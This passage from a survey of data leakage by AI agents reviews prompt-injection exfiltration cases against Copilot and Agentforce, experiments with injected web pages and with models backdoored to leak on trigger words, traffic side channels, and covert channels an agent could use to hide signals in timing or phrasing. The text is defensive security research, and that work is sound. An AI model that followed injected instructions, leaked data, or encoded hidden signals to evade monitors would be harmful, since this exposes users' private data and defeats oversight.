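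Other accounts describe different routes. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) says that the employee's browser loaded an image whose address contained the data, or that Slack fetched a link to make a preview. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) names the same two routes. The accounts do not necessarily conflict, because a browser normally has to look up an unfamiliar domain before loading an image from it. But they leave unclear whether the lookup carried the stolen data or only came before the request that did.

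If the data is in the image's address, a company only needs to block the connection to the outside server, but if it is in the domain name, the company has to block the lookup too.

Salesforce already had a control, Trusted URLs, that was supposed to block links and images from unapproved domains. Antipov explains that it parsed certain kinds of addresses incorrectly. Salesforce had tightened its rules about which domains to trust after ForcedLeak, but those rules could not help when the software did not identify a domain as untrusted.

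Agentforce could also show the employee a message that it had blocked the content, even though the data had already left. Antipov compares this with a flaw in the coding tool Kiro, where data could leave before the user pressed the button to allow it. A test of either control has to examine the network traffic, since the message on the screen can be wrong.

Zenity reported SalesBleed on 1 June. Poireault says Salesforce fixed the Trusted URLs flaw on 18 August, while Antipov and 三村 say Zenity confirmed the fix on 19 August. Changes to how Agentforce posts in Slack took until 21 September. 三村 found no reports of the flaws being used in a real attack.

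### ReLeak and the growing number of exits

In 2026, the team that found EchoLeak, by then part of the security company Cato Networks, reported three more ways for an email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without a click (Simonovich, 2026, *ReLeak*). *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives the details and the dates of Microsoft's fixes.

| Where Copilot put the data | What then contacted the outside server | Vulnerability number | Fixed in 2026 |
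|---|---|---|---|
| In code that it ran | The code itself, from a sandbox meant to have no network access | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |
| In a link inside an Office or PDF file that it saved | Microsoft's background processing of the file | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
| In an image's address | Microsoft's search service, Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |

The image leak exploited the same central mistake as EchoLeak, which was to trust a service that would fetch outside addresses. Microsoft had dealt with the Teams service that did this, but Bing would do much the same thing. Repairing one trusted service does not identify the others that will contact an outside server on request.

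The leak through saved files is harder to anticipate, because saving a document inside the company does not look like communication, and the request came later from software that was only processing the file. Monitoring Copilot's tool calls would have shown it saving a document, but recognising the leak would also have required knowing what Microsoft's other systems do with new documents.

The researchers sent the three reports to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft rated the code leak critical and fixed it within two months, but the other two fixes took at least 83 days. Cato knows of no affected customers. It argues that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato, too, sells AI security products, but the dates and fixes support the narrower point that fixing EchoLeak left similar paths open.

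Other researchers found further leaks in Copilot between these two sets of findings. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a leak through the preview of an HTML page. Microsoft has since fixed it. In June 2026 the company Varonis disclosed another leak, SearchLeak. *Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot into a one-click data theft tool* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes it as a chain of three bugs that needed one click from the user. According to The Next Web, it worked despite the extra safeguards in the enterprise version of Copilot's search.

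Not counting SearchLeak, researchers had reported at least six ways for data to leave Microsoft 365 Copilot by August 2026: a clickable link, an image through Teams, an HTML preview, an image through Bing, a link in a saved file, and code. Faisal notes that each ability Copilot gained, such as writing files or running code, added another. A complete list could therefore become incomplete after the next update.

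Because there are so many exits, it makes sense to put controls where several paths meet. Software could check Copilot's output for outside addresses before it reaches a chat window, a document or a messaging app. That one rule would cover many of the links and images above, but it would have to recognise every form an address can take, as the failures in EchoLeak and SalesBleed show. The check would also miss code that contacts a server directly, so the sandbox needs its own network block.

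## Controlled experiments on agents that leak

Disclosed cases can show that a path existed, but not how often an agent will use it. Researchers estimate that by running agents on the same tasks many times under fixed conditions and counting the leaks. The published rates range from under 10% to nearly 100%, partly because researchers count different things as leaks and only some experiments include an attacker.

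### Web requests after a prompt injection

In the *Silent Egress* experiments, which eBay researchers published in February 2026, the user always asked an agent to summarise a web page. The harness put the page's text and metadata into the model's context, including parts the user would not normally see. In the attack runs, this material contained an instruction to send a secret from the context to an outside server.

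The researchers varied which of four parts of the page held the instruction, whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction asked for the secret all at once or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The agent contacted the outside server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%. In 95% of the successful attacks the final answer looked harmless, so a check of the answer would have missed them.

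For this reason, the researchers counted requests arriving at their own outside server, so nobody had to judge whether an answer looked suspicious. The server received nothing in 120 control runs with ordinary pages, so the count had no false alarms.

However, a request can reach the server without containing the secret. When the instruction asked for everything at once, the agent contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs, and in about 97% of runs the first request contained sensitive data. When the instruction asked for pieces, the agent made contact in 185 of 240 runs, but the first request contained recognisable sensitive data in only 26%. The 88% figure probably overstates how often an attacker would have obtained the secret.

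The researchers also tested defences, with 30 runs each, against a version of the attack that had always succeeded. Telling the model in its standing instructions never to obey web pages reduced the attack's success rate to 67%. Marking the web text as untrusted made no difference on its own, but the two measures together reduced the rate to 57%. An allowlist stopped every leak, but this was almost guaranteed because the researchers had chosen a destination server that was clearly not on the list. An attacker who used an account on an approved service, as in the Cowork case, could have got past it.

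Two filters on outgoing addresses also let nothing through, but those results are harder to interpret. With a filter for words such as "password", the agent tried to send data in only 23% of runs, and with a filter for random-looking text it never tried. A filter that checks requests after the model has made them should not change how often the model tries. The paper suggests that the model avoided random-looking text because of the monitoring, but does not explain how the model would have known about it.

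The conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers used one small model with 7 billion parameters, gave it minimal instructions and placed the secret directly in its context. They argue that stronger models might do worse, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow injected ones better. Anthropic has published far lower rates for newer models, which suggests the opposite. The tests are too different to compare directly, but the 88% rate is clearly not a reasonable estimate for current commercial agents.

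### Models tampered with before release

Resistance to prompt injection does not help if someone has trained the model itself to leak. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (April 2026) tested this by training three downloadable models, with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters, to read the user's stored details and send them to an outside server whenever a question contained certain ordinary words from a chosen field, such as live streaming or dementia care.

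The models leaked on 94.3% to 98.8% of questions containing those words. On 5,000 general questions, a model trained to react to a single word leaked by mistake about 1% of the time, and one that needed two or more words did so at most 0.3% of the time. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell by less than 1%. Someone who downloaded such a model and tried it on general questions would therefore probably notice nothing wrong.

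These rates mainly measure how well the training worked. They show that an attacker could build such a model, but they are not evidence that anyone has released one. The researchers counted a leak when the model requested the right tool calls in the right order, in a sandbox with invented user data. In a real deployment, the harness could still refuse to contact the server. The researchers also tested two filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, but set them up to inspect the documents returned by a search, so the filters could not block the outgoing request.

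The study also estimates, without running any conversations, that a tampered model could collect 7.8 of a user's 10 personal details over five turns. This assumes a cooperative user, and the estimate falls to 0.8 details if the user has only a one-in-four chance of staying engaged at each turn. The printed totals do not match the paper's formula, so they are best treated as rough illustrations.

### Coding agents that act without asking

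A person can stop a leak only if the agent asks before it acts. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared what eight coding agents did without the user's approval. They recorded the messages between each agent and its model, and examined the agents' code where they could. They did not name the products, because vendors were still dealing with their reports.

| Action | Agents that did not ask the user first |
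|---|---|
| Reading files outside the current project | Three |
| Writing files outside the current project | One |
| Running terminal commands | One by default, and another that let the model decide whether to ask |
| Fetching a web page | One of the four with a built-in tool for this |

One agent always asked before using its own web tool, but it let outside developers decide whether the tools in their extensions should ask. Of the ten most-installed extensions that offered tools, seven did not ask, including a web search extension from Microsoft.

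Lee and colleagues showed that an attacker could leak data by combining actions such as reading a file and fetching a page. Reading a file does not leak it, and fetching a page is harmless if the request contains nothing private. In four agents, they sent out files from anywhere on the computer without approval, and in five they ran commands of their choice. In one of the agents, the data left through a feature for displaying diagrams, which could load images from outside servers. An administrator who listed only the agent's tools would have missed this channel.

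The study shows what was possible in each product but does not measure how often an attack would succeed. It dates from 2025, and the vendors may have changed their products since. By the time of publication, they had fixed two of the 15 listed problems and given them public vulnerability numbers. They had declined to change some other behaviour because they considered it intended. Even when an agent asks for permission, its user may approve almost every request, as Claude Code's users did.

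### Several channels in one test

A benchmark that checks only final answers can make an agent look safer than it is. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) recorded seven channels: final answers, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, shared memory, logs and saved files. Its 1,000 scenarios covered healthcare, finance, law and business. A typical scenario gave the agents 29 private items, but the task required only three. In a scheduling task, for instance, an agent needs the patient's name but not the diagnosis.

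The researchers tried every scenario on five models, both with a single agent and with one agent delegating work to another. After they excluded a few incomplete runs, 4,979 remained. The table gives the two-agent results, except for tool inputs, which come from a separate sample of 100 scenarios per model.

| Where unnecessary private data appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final answer | 27.2% |
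| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% |
| Tool inputs | 62–86%, depending on the model |

A single agent leaked data in 43.2% of its final answers. Dividing the work among several agents lowered that rate but exposed more data elsewhere. A filter on final answers could not prevent this other exposure. In a separate test, one such filter cut leaks in final answers from 48% to 1% but left the rate inside the system at 31%.

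In 41.7% of all runs, the final answer was clean but another channel leaked. Since 68.9% of runs leaked somewhere, checking only final answers would have missed about 60% of the runs with a leak. The paper's summary understates this by giving 41.7% as the share of violations missed.

Some of these may not count as leaks. A message from one agent to another may stay inside the company and so have no receiver outside the trust boundary. El Yagoubi and colleagues count it anyway, because privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR also limit unnecessary sharing inside an organisation. The figure for tool inputs is the most relevant to outbound channels, because these inputs can go to other companies' services, but it is based on the least data. In the sample used for that figure, the final answers leaked almost nothing.

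Half of the scenarios included an attack, but this hardly affected the leak rate. Messages between agents leaked in 69.3% of runs with no attack, 70.6% with a weak attack and 66.3% with a strong one. The paper attributes the high overall rate partly to attacks, but its own breakdown does not support this. The agents apparently passed on whole files of background information routinely. The absolute rate also depends on the set-up, since four popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems leaked in only 28% to 35% of a smaller set of runs without attacks.

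All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The messages leaked information in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large, but in all five models they leaked more often than the final answers did.

Huang and colleagues compared three kinds of system in tests that all involved an attacker. Agents with a memory of past conversations leaked nearly everything they had retrieved. Systems that search a document collection leaked often, but usually only in part. For systems that use tools, the results depended heavily on how much of the tool's activity the user could see.

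Both studies found that searching for exact copies misses leaks. El Yagoubi and colleagues sorted 226 leaks by how their software had detected them. In 184, the model had rephrased the information, for example by describing a condition instead of giving its medical code. Only a second language model acting as a judge caught those. In a test, the judge missed 7.4% of leaks and raised false alarms on 4.8% of harmless passages.

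### Search queries that add up

A research agent that combines private files with web searches can reveal the files' contents through its queries, even if nobody has tampered with the model or injected instructions. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 1,001 research tasks, most of which alternate between a fictional company's documents and public web pages. Within a task, the agent needs a detail from the answer to one question to work on the next.

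In the paper's example, an agent searches the web twice for the growth in a grocer's online traffic in 2020, then finds the figure, 15%, in the company's own files. The next question is about something else that also involves 15%, so the agent includes that number in a web query. Each query looks harmless, but someone who sees all three can guess that the grocer's traffic grew by 15%.

The observer in the experiment was another language model, which saw only the agent's queries, in order. Someone at a search company or the maker of a browser extension might see the same information. The researchers counted a leak if the observer recovered at least one private fact, fully or in part. They tested six models on 344 tasks, with and without an instruction to avoid revealing private information in queries.

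| Model | Tasks with a leak | With the privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.9% | 34.8% |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 39.6% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.4% | 27.2% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 19.1% | 17.9% |
| Gemma4-31B-IT | 9.7% | 1.9% |

These figures include cases where the observer received a list of questions about the company and had to guess the answers. Without the list, it stated a private fact fully and correctly in only 2.3% to 14.6% of tasks. Gemma leaked least and also solved the most tasks, so a useful research agent does not have to leak much. The instruction worked well for Gemma but had no effect on StepFun.

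Training changed the results more than the instruction did. When Gurung and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model only to solve more tasks, its success rate rose from 48.7% to 59.3%, but its leak rate rose from 34.0% to 51.8%. The model had learned to search more, which gave the observer more queries to draw inferences from. When they also penalised leaks during training, the model solved 58.1% of tasks and leaked in 6.5%. It still made more web queries than the original model, but far fewer of them named the company.

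The leak rate also depends on which model is the observer. When the researchers repeated the measurement on 100 tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 in place of StepFun, the share of tasks with a leak rose from 38.3% to 52.0% for the original Qwen model. Opus also graded the guesses, so some of the increase may come from more generous grading. Still, a better model could later infer more from a query log that seems safe today, and the company cannot take the queries back.

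The tasks were designed to induce agents to leak, and the observer saw every query from one task and no others. A real search company would see queries from many tasks and users mixed together, which would make the facts harder to reconstruct. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting what would happen in ordinary use.

### Clicks and filters

Agents on shopping sites can reveal private information without typing anything. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) sent agents to the live Amazon and eBay sites with 180 shopping tasks. Each request mixed useful details with irrelevant ones. For example, a person looking for glucose test strips might also mention a recent divorce. The agent could reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box, or by clicking a filter or product that refers to it. The site can record either action.

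The study covered three OpenAI models and two frameworks for controlling a browser, in 1,080 runs. According to its summary, agents revealed five times as much through their behaviour as through text. That ratio comes from GPT-4o on Amazon with the framework Browser-Use, where the researchers counted 905 explicit disclosures through clicks and similar actions and 182 through typing. On eBay, the same model and framework disclosed more through typing (58) than through actions (28).

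The ratio also leaves out details that the site would have to infer. On Amazon, there were 325 such details in typed text and 45 in actions. Adding them to the explicit ones gives 950 disclosures through actions and 507 through text, so the ratio falls from five to less than two. The count also treats all irrelevant details alike, although a divorce is more sensitive than a preference for Bluetooth. The language model that judged the inferences was given the agent's stated next goal, which a website cannot see, so it may have found disclosures that a real site would miss.

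The narrower finding still matters for monitoring agents, because a scanner that reads only typed text would miss many disclosures. OpenAI's check for public addresses might miss them too, because the agent's choice of a public product page can reveal information. The choice of address also revealed information in CamoLeak, but here nobody intended to send any.

Telling the agent not to use irrelevant information seemed to backfire. In a small test with 13 invented shoppers, disclosures rose from about 59 to 86 per 100 actions. Roh and colleagues suspect the warning drew the model's attention to that information. Removing the information before the agent started worked better and raised the share of completed tasks by up to 17.9 percentage points.

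### Channels that nobody recorded

More runs make a measured rate more precise. If an agent's true leak rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no leaks in *n* independent runs is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This chance is about 5% when *r* is 3/*n*, so seeing no leaks in *n* runs suggests with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 3/*n*. That limit is about 10% for the 30 runs with an allowlist in *Silent Egress* and about 0.4% for the 720 failed attempts in Anthropic's commissioned test.

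This calculation applies only to the attacks the researchers tried and the channels they recorded. *Silent Egress* did not examine name lookups or timing, so even a million clean runs would be no evidence about leaks through either. Gurung and colleagues gave their observer the search queries but not the pages the agent opened. El Yagoubi and colleagues built their software to record seven channels but measured only three in every run.

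The history of these benchmarks gives some reason to expect further omissions. According to Roh and colleagues, earlier tests of unprompted leaks on websites looked at what agents typed and ignored what they clicked, so they could have given a low leakage score to an agent that revealed a great deal through its clicks. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) found no benchmark that tests an agent across all the kinds of data it handles under a single privacy policy.

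Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference suggests a test that depends less on guessing how information might leave. Researchers could run the same task twice, changing only the secret, and compare everything an outside observer could see, including the content, timing and size of the traffic. Any consistent difference would be a sign of a leak, even if they could not recognise the secret in the output. They would need to repeat the comparison many times, since a language model often acts differently even when nothing has changed.

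## Measurements of timing, size and traffic patterns

Encryption hides the content of an agent's traffic from anyone watching the network, but not how much the agent sends, when it sends it or which sites it contacts. Researchers have used this information to infer what people ask chatbots about and what their agents are doing.

If an agent visits several cancer charities' websites because its user asked about a diagnosis, the user's internet provider can guess the subject. This is a side channel, because the leak is unintentional. If a tampered agent spaces out its requests so that someone timing them can work out the diagnosis, it is using a covert timing channel. The measurements below all concern side channels. The work on covert channels consists of a design and some calculations.

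### What encryption leaves visible

Websites and AI services normally encrypt their traffic with a standard called TLS. An encrypted chunk of data is longer than the original by a small constant, so its size reveals the size of the text inside. Chatbots stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it, so someone on the same Wi-Fi network sees a series of packets whose sizes follow the lengths of the words.

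In 2024 Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to propose sentences that fit an observed sequence of token lengths. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), they reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 53%. The network company Cloudflare responded by adding a string of random length to each token it streamed.

### Conversation topics

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) examined whether an observer could pick out conversations on one chosen topic. The two Microsoft researchers put 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering to 28 models, 100 times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the sizes of the encrypted packets in the replies and the intervals between them. They trained three kinds of classifier (programs that learn to sort examples into categories), based on decision trees, a recurrent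 neural network and the language model BERT. They tested these on versions of the question that were not used in training.

The measure combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. A score of 100% means the classifier can find every conversation on the topic without a false alarm. The best classifier scored at least 98% for 13 of the 28 models, and 71.2% for the least exposed, Amazon's Nova Lite. The paper's text puts 17 models above 98%, but its results table does not support that. Sizes usually revealed more than intervals. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave a score of 100%, and intervals alone gave at most 64.3%.

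Nearly half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering, a far larger share than an internet provider would see. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a network with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they report that an observer could find 5–20% of the money laundering conversations with 100% precision.

That projection is weak because it rests on a small test set. The printed percentages are consistent with a set of about 2,340 unrelated questions, and seeing no false alarms in that many tries shows only that the false-alarm rate is probably below 3/2,340. At that rate, an observer who found one of five target conversations among 50,000 others would also flag about 64 unrelated ones. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. They also point out that more training data improved the classifier, and that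 a real observer could watch the same person over many conversations.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixed the problem by the end of August, Mistral followed in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined, and several never replied. All of the scores above predate the fixes. OpenAI and Microsoft chose random padding, as Cloudflare had, but in a test on Microsoft's GPT-4o mini, padding lowered the score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or still think the remaining risk is probably not practical to exploit with current methods. This is plausible because a classifier with that score may raise far too many false alarms to find a rare topic.

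### Which agent, and which task

Agents produce more varied traffic than chatbots because they pause to use tools and exchange files. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, trained a neural network on the encrypted traffic between users and 50 specialised agents. The network identified the agent correctly 86.7% of the time and distinguished five kinds of behaviour, such as searching the web or generating an image, with 94.1% accuracy.

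Knowing which agents someone uses can also help reveal that person's occupation. Zhang and colleagues sorted occupations into 12 groups and guessed each user's group from the agents they used. The right group was among the top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations with more exposure to AI, and for 58.9% across all occupations. For 49 real participants, the figure was 69.1%. Three random guesses would include the right group about a quarter of the time if the groups were equally common.

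An observer may also be able to tell from traffic what a team of agents is working on. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded traffic from teams of two to five agents doing ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs or analysing contracts. A random forest classifier identified the kind of task with 85–86% accuracy, against 10% for random guessing. With traffic from only one agent, its accuracy was 66.5–78%.

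When Pouryousef and colleagues removed everything related to size from the data, accuracy fell to 54–59%. Padding every packet to the same length would therefore leave a good deal of information in the rhythm of the work. In a separate test on 60,000 chatbot conversations, a classifier that saw only the replies' traffic could tell which of six kinds of request the user had made 67.4% of the time. (The paper's summary gives higher figures for both tests than its main results do: 90.7% for tasks and 76.7% for requests.)

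The test conditions helped the observer, because every agent in the teams used the same small model on a local machine and the classifier only had to choose among ten tasks it had already seen. Average accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the classifier was trained on teams that worked through a central planner and tested on teams whose members talked directly, or vice versa.

*ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports more modest results from 3,114 runs of agents with real tools. In 72.7% of runs, the best of 13 classifiers recognised which of five broad kinds of work the agent was doing. For single steps, such as a search or a page fetch, the best classifier was right 46.2% of the time when choosing among 47 groups. Rare steps were especially hard to recognise.

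Li and colleagues tested 13 classifiers that a company's network administrators might use to spot misuse without reading private content. All 13 were more than 90% accurate at separating malicious runs from harmless ones, but labelling every run harmless would have scored 90.4%, because 189 of the 209 test runs were harmless. Seven of the classifiers missed more than half of the malicious runs. The classifiers did best on attacks against websites, which generate unusual traffic, and worst on malicious code, whose encrypted traffic looks like that of ordinary programming. An agent that emails a salary letter to the wrong person would presumably be at least as hard to spot.

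### The sites a research agent visits

A research agent running on someone's own computer contacts websites directly, so the internet provider can see which sites it visits from DNS lookups or the start of each encrypted connection. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) found that such agents visit about 70 to 140 sites per query. They gave GPT-4o the list of sites and five worked examples, and asked it to reconstruct the user's request.

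Another language model rated how similar each reconstruction was to the original request, from 0 to 1. On the main set of 20 requests, the reconstructions matched the user's purpose (0.77 on average) and the kind of source needed (0.74) more closely than the specific subject (0.52). On another set of 20, the score for purpose was only 0.59. The paper's summary says the attack recovers "over 73%" of this knowledge, but the scores are similarity ratings, so they do not mean that 73% of requests were recovered.

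Adding the timing of the visits did not consistently improve the results. The names of the sites revealed the request, and neither padding nor delay hides those names. A VPN, which sends all traffic through another company's server, would hide them from the internet provider. But the VPN company can then watch the traffic, and *PersonaFingerprint* (2026) counts VPN providers among the possible observers.

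Jeong and colleagues also tried running a decoy request on a related subject alongside each real one. This lowered the score for purpose from 0.77 to 0.61 but required a second research task. Visiting a tenth as many sites had the same effect on the score and hardly changed the quality of the agent's reports, which a language model rated 8.54 instead of 8.55. Visiting fewer sites also saves time, so it is the better defence where it works, but it can't help when the one site an agent needs is revealing.

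### Caches shared between customers

Another customer of the same AI provider can detect some timing leaks without watching the network. Many requests begin with the same text, such as an agent's standing instructions, so providers cache the results of processing it. A later request that begins the same way gets a faster reply. If customers share the cache, one of them can learn from a fast reply that somebody else recently sent the same text. Lampson's confined service could leak similarly, by affecting how fast the machine ran for others.

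*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) reports tests of 17 providers in September and October 2024. Eight showed signs of caching, and seven of those shared the cache among all their users. At least five made changes after the researchers told them about the findings.

A fix at the provider may not protect customers who reach it through another company. *CacheProbe* (2026) found that OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks all kept accounts separate when customers used them directly. But through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, one account could benefit from text that another had sent. This happened with all three providers in OpenRouter's default mode, probably because they treated its customers as a single account.

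*CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that how easily someone could exploit such a leak depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the load on the system and the hardware. Giving each customer a separate cache closes the channel, but the provider then has to process common text again for every customer. *Mirage* (2026) proposes keeping the shared cache and disguising the timing only when requests look like probing. This saves work, but the system has to recognise the probing first.

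### Signals an agent could send on purpose

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system in which agents have no direct access to the network and instead ask a gateway to perform specific approved actions, such as sending a message. Zhao and colleagues say that covert channels still "cannot be completely eliminated", and list four that would remain.

| Channel | What the agent could vary | Proposed limit |
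|---|---|---|
| Timing | The interval between requests | Release requests together in fixed time windows |
| Size | The length of an acceptable output | Pad outputs to fixed-size blocks |
| Presence | Whether it makes a request at all | Limit the number of requests |
| Choice | Which of several acceptable outputs it produces | Require a template or a fixed set of values |

The choice of output is the hardest to control because every option is acceptable, so a person reading the output would find nothing wrong with it. Suppose the office assistant may end an email with any of eight equally polite phrases. Its choice can convey the answers to three yes-or-no questions, or 3 bits, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Ten such emails can carry 30 bits, and 43 could carry a 128-bit encryption key.

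The agent's choice among eight phrases can carry at most three bits, and only if the receiver knows what each phrase stands for and the agent is free to pick any of them. A template that allows only two phrases reduces the maximum to one bit. Requiring a single phrase removes the channel, as does having the harness pick the phrase at random. These measures help little with a summary of a long report, because an agent could write it acceptably in countless ways.

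Zhao and colleagues did not build a working system or measure any of these channels. They made their list by reasoning about the design, so we can't use it to estimate how much information an actual agent could send or how often a receiver would misread that information.

### The cost of padding and delay

Padding messages limits how much information their sizes can carry, but it uses more bandwidth. If a message can be any length from 1 to 4,096 bytes, its size can carry up to 12 bits. Rounding each message up to a multiple of 1,024 bytes leaves four possible sizes, which can carry up to two bits, and adds about 500 bytes to an average message. Padding every message to 4,096 bytes would remove the size channel, but it would make short messages many times longer.

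For most of the models McDonald and Bar Or tested, sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk, with a delay that a reader would barely notice. Batching helped much less with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, where the score fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash already sent about 55 tokens at a time and still scored 83.5%.

The delays are worse when a gateway batches an agent's requests. With one-minute windows, a request waits half a minute on average. An agent that needs 20 web pages, each chosen after reading the last, would take about 20 minutes. The agent could still choose which minute of an hour to send a message in, which carries up to log₂60, or about 5.9 bits. Ten-minute windows would reduce that to 2.6 bits and raise the average wait to five minutes.

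A service can also send fake packets among the real ones. This keeps replies fast, but in McDonald and Bar Or's simulation it doubled or tripled the traffic and lowered the attack's score against GPT-4o mini only from 98.1% to 93.3%.

Fixed-rate sending offers the strongest protection against someone watching the network. The sender transmits packets of equal size at equal intervals and fills them with meaningless data when it has nothing to send. At ten 1,000-byte packets a second, an agent would send 864 megabytes a day even if it did no work, and a one-megabyte file would take 100 seconds. Random delays, like the fuzzy time used in older operating systems, add less overhead but protect less.

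### What an ordinary recipient can learn

Disguising network traffic doesn't hide a message from its recipient. A client's mail program shows an email's real text and arrival time even if the email was padded in transit.

None of these studies measured how much a deployed agent's timing reveals to such a recipient. Most of the observers in them could see the packets of a whole conversation or task, while a client may see one email a day. But the client also knows what they asked and how long a reply usually takes. If an answer that normally comes within a minute takes 20, the client might guess that the agent had to get someone's approval. That guess could just as well be wrong, because a busy server or a slow mail system could cause the same delay.

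*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) covers how to identify web agents and attribute them to their makers, which is related to but different from finding out what private information affected an agent's timing. Researchers could measure that effect with a noninterference test that records only when each email, edit or page visit reaches its recipient. The test would have to include real mail systems and working hours, since the delays they add may hide most of the signal.

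## Records from deployed agents and the published catalogues

Demonstrations and experiments show what agents can leak, but far fewer records show what they leak in ordinary use. The best records concern passwords and access keys in published code, because outsiders can search public code and count what they find. Most of these leaks appear to have been accidents, and the main public catalogues of threats to agents cover them only indirectly because they concentrate on attacks.

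### Secrets in code commits

Programmers call passwords, access keys and similar credentials "secrets". GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. GitGuardian sells software that detects such leaks, so it benefits from alarming figures, but its sample of 1.94 billion commits is very large.

Commits that credited Claude Code as a co-author leaked a secret 3.2% of the time, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. They made up 0.4% of public commits but leaked about 260,000 secrets that anyone could read, 0.9% of the total.

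These figures do not show that the agent caused the extra leaks. From April onward, Claude Code's commits were about twice as long as other commits, so the leak rate per line may have been much the same. Inexperience could also explain part of the gap, if new developers relied more on Claude Code than others did. GitGuardian found that 54% of the developers active on GitHub in 2025 had made their first commit that year. It warns against blaming the tool alone, because developers still control what they commit.

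GitGuardian recognises these commits by a line that credits the tool. A commit without that line counts as human, even if an agent wrote all of it. Such mistakes probably make the two groups look more alike than they are.

The gap had also closed by December, when GitGuardian reports 13 secrets per 1,000 Claude Code commits, about the same as the human rate. Its figure for August, the peak, is 31 per 1,000, about 2.4 times the human rate. GitGuardian links the improvement to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, but it also reports that the rate had been falling since August.

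The yearly and monthly figures are inconsistent. A yearly rate of 3.2% is 32 per 1,000, which is higher than the worst month, and an average cannot exceed the highest value in it. Either the two figures were calculated differently or one of them is wrong. It is safer to conclude that Claude Code's commits leaked more than others in mid-2025 and about as much by December. The often-repeated claim that AI doubles the leak rate was therefore out of date when GitGuardian published it in March 2026.

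The claim also appears in an OECD incident database, in the entry *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026). The entry's summary is AI-generated and based on GitGuardian's figures, so it is not independent confirmation.

Even at the human rate, Claude Code's 2.16 million commits in December would have contained about 28,000 secrets. Many would likely stay usable for years. When GitGuardian retested credentials that had worked in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

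### Passwords saved by a permission button

A coding agent can also expose a secret without writing it into the code. Claude Code asks the user before it runs a new command. According to TechTalks' *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*, if the user chooses to always allow the command, Claude Code saves its exact text in a hidden settings file in the project's folder. If the command contains a password, anyone who publishes the whole folder also publishes the password.

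In November 2026 the security company Apiiro reported how often this had happened on GitHub. Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, counts 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories, including database passwords and access keys. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) lists 1,122 secrets in the settings files and 1,160 elsewhere, such as in old versions of projects and saved chats with the agent. These add up to 2,282 rather than 2,539, probably because the 1,122 is a count of files, some of which held several secrets.

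An earlier scan gives a better idea of the rate. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that a security firm examined about 46,500 published software packages in April. The firm found the settings file in 428 of them, and 33 of those files, in 30 packages, contained working credentials. That is about one in 13 of the files and one in 1,550 of all the packages examined.

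Security professionals make this mistake too. One writes on the site ironPeak that he approved commands after glancing at them for half a second and later found database passwords and access keys in his project's public history.

In this case, the user's answer to a permission request, which is meant to prevent leaks, created the copy that leaked. The agent did not have to send anything to an outsider. A monitor on its tool calls would have recorded an ordinary command, and perhaps an ordinary commit some days later. To find this path, someone would have had to ask what the harness stores, where it stores it and who might eventually receive the folder.

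Steve Guiguere of Check Point, another security company, told TechTalks that existing scanners often miss these credentials because they sit inside saved commands rather than in source code. The two scans show that software can find them once its makers know where to look. Leaving the settings file out of future commits does not remove it from the project's history, so developers also have to cancel the exposed credentials. The harness could prevent new cases by removing passwords from a command before saving it.

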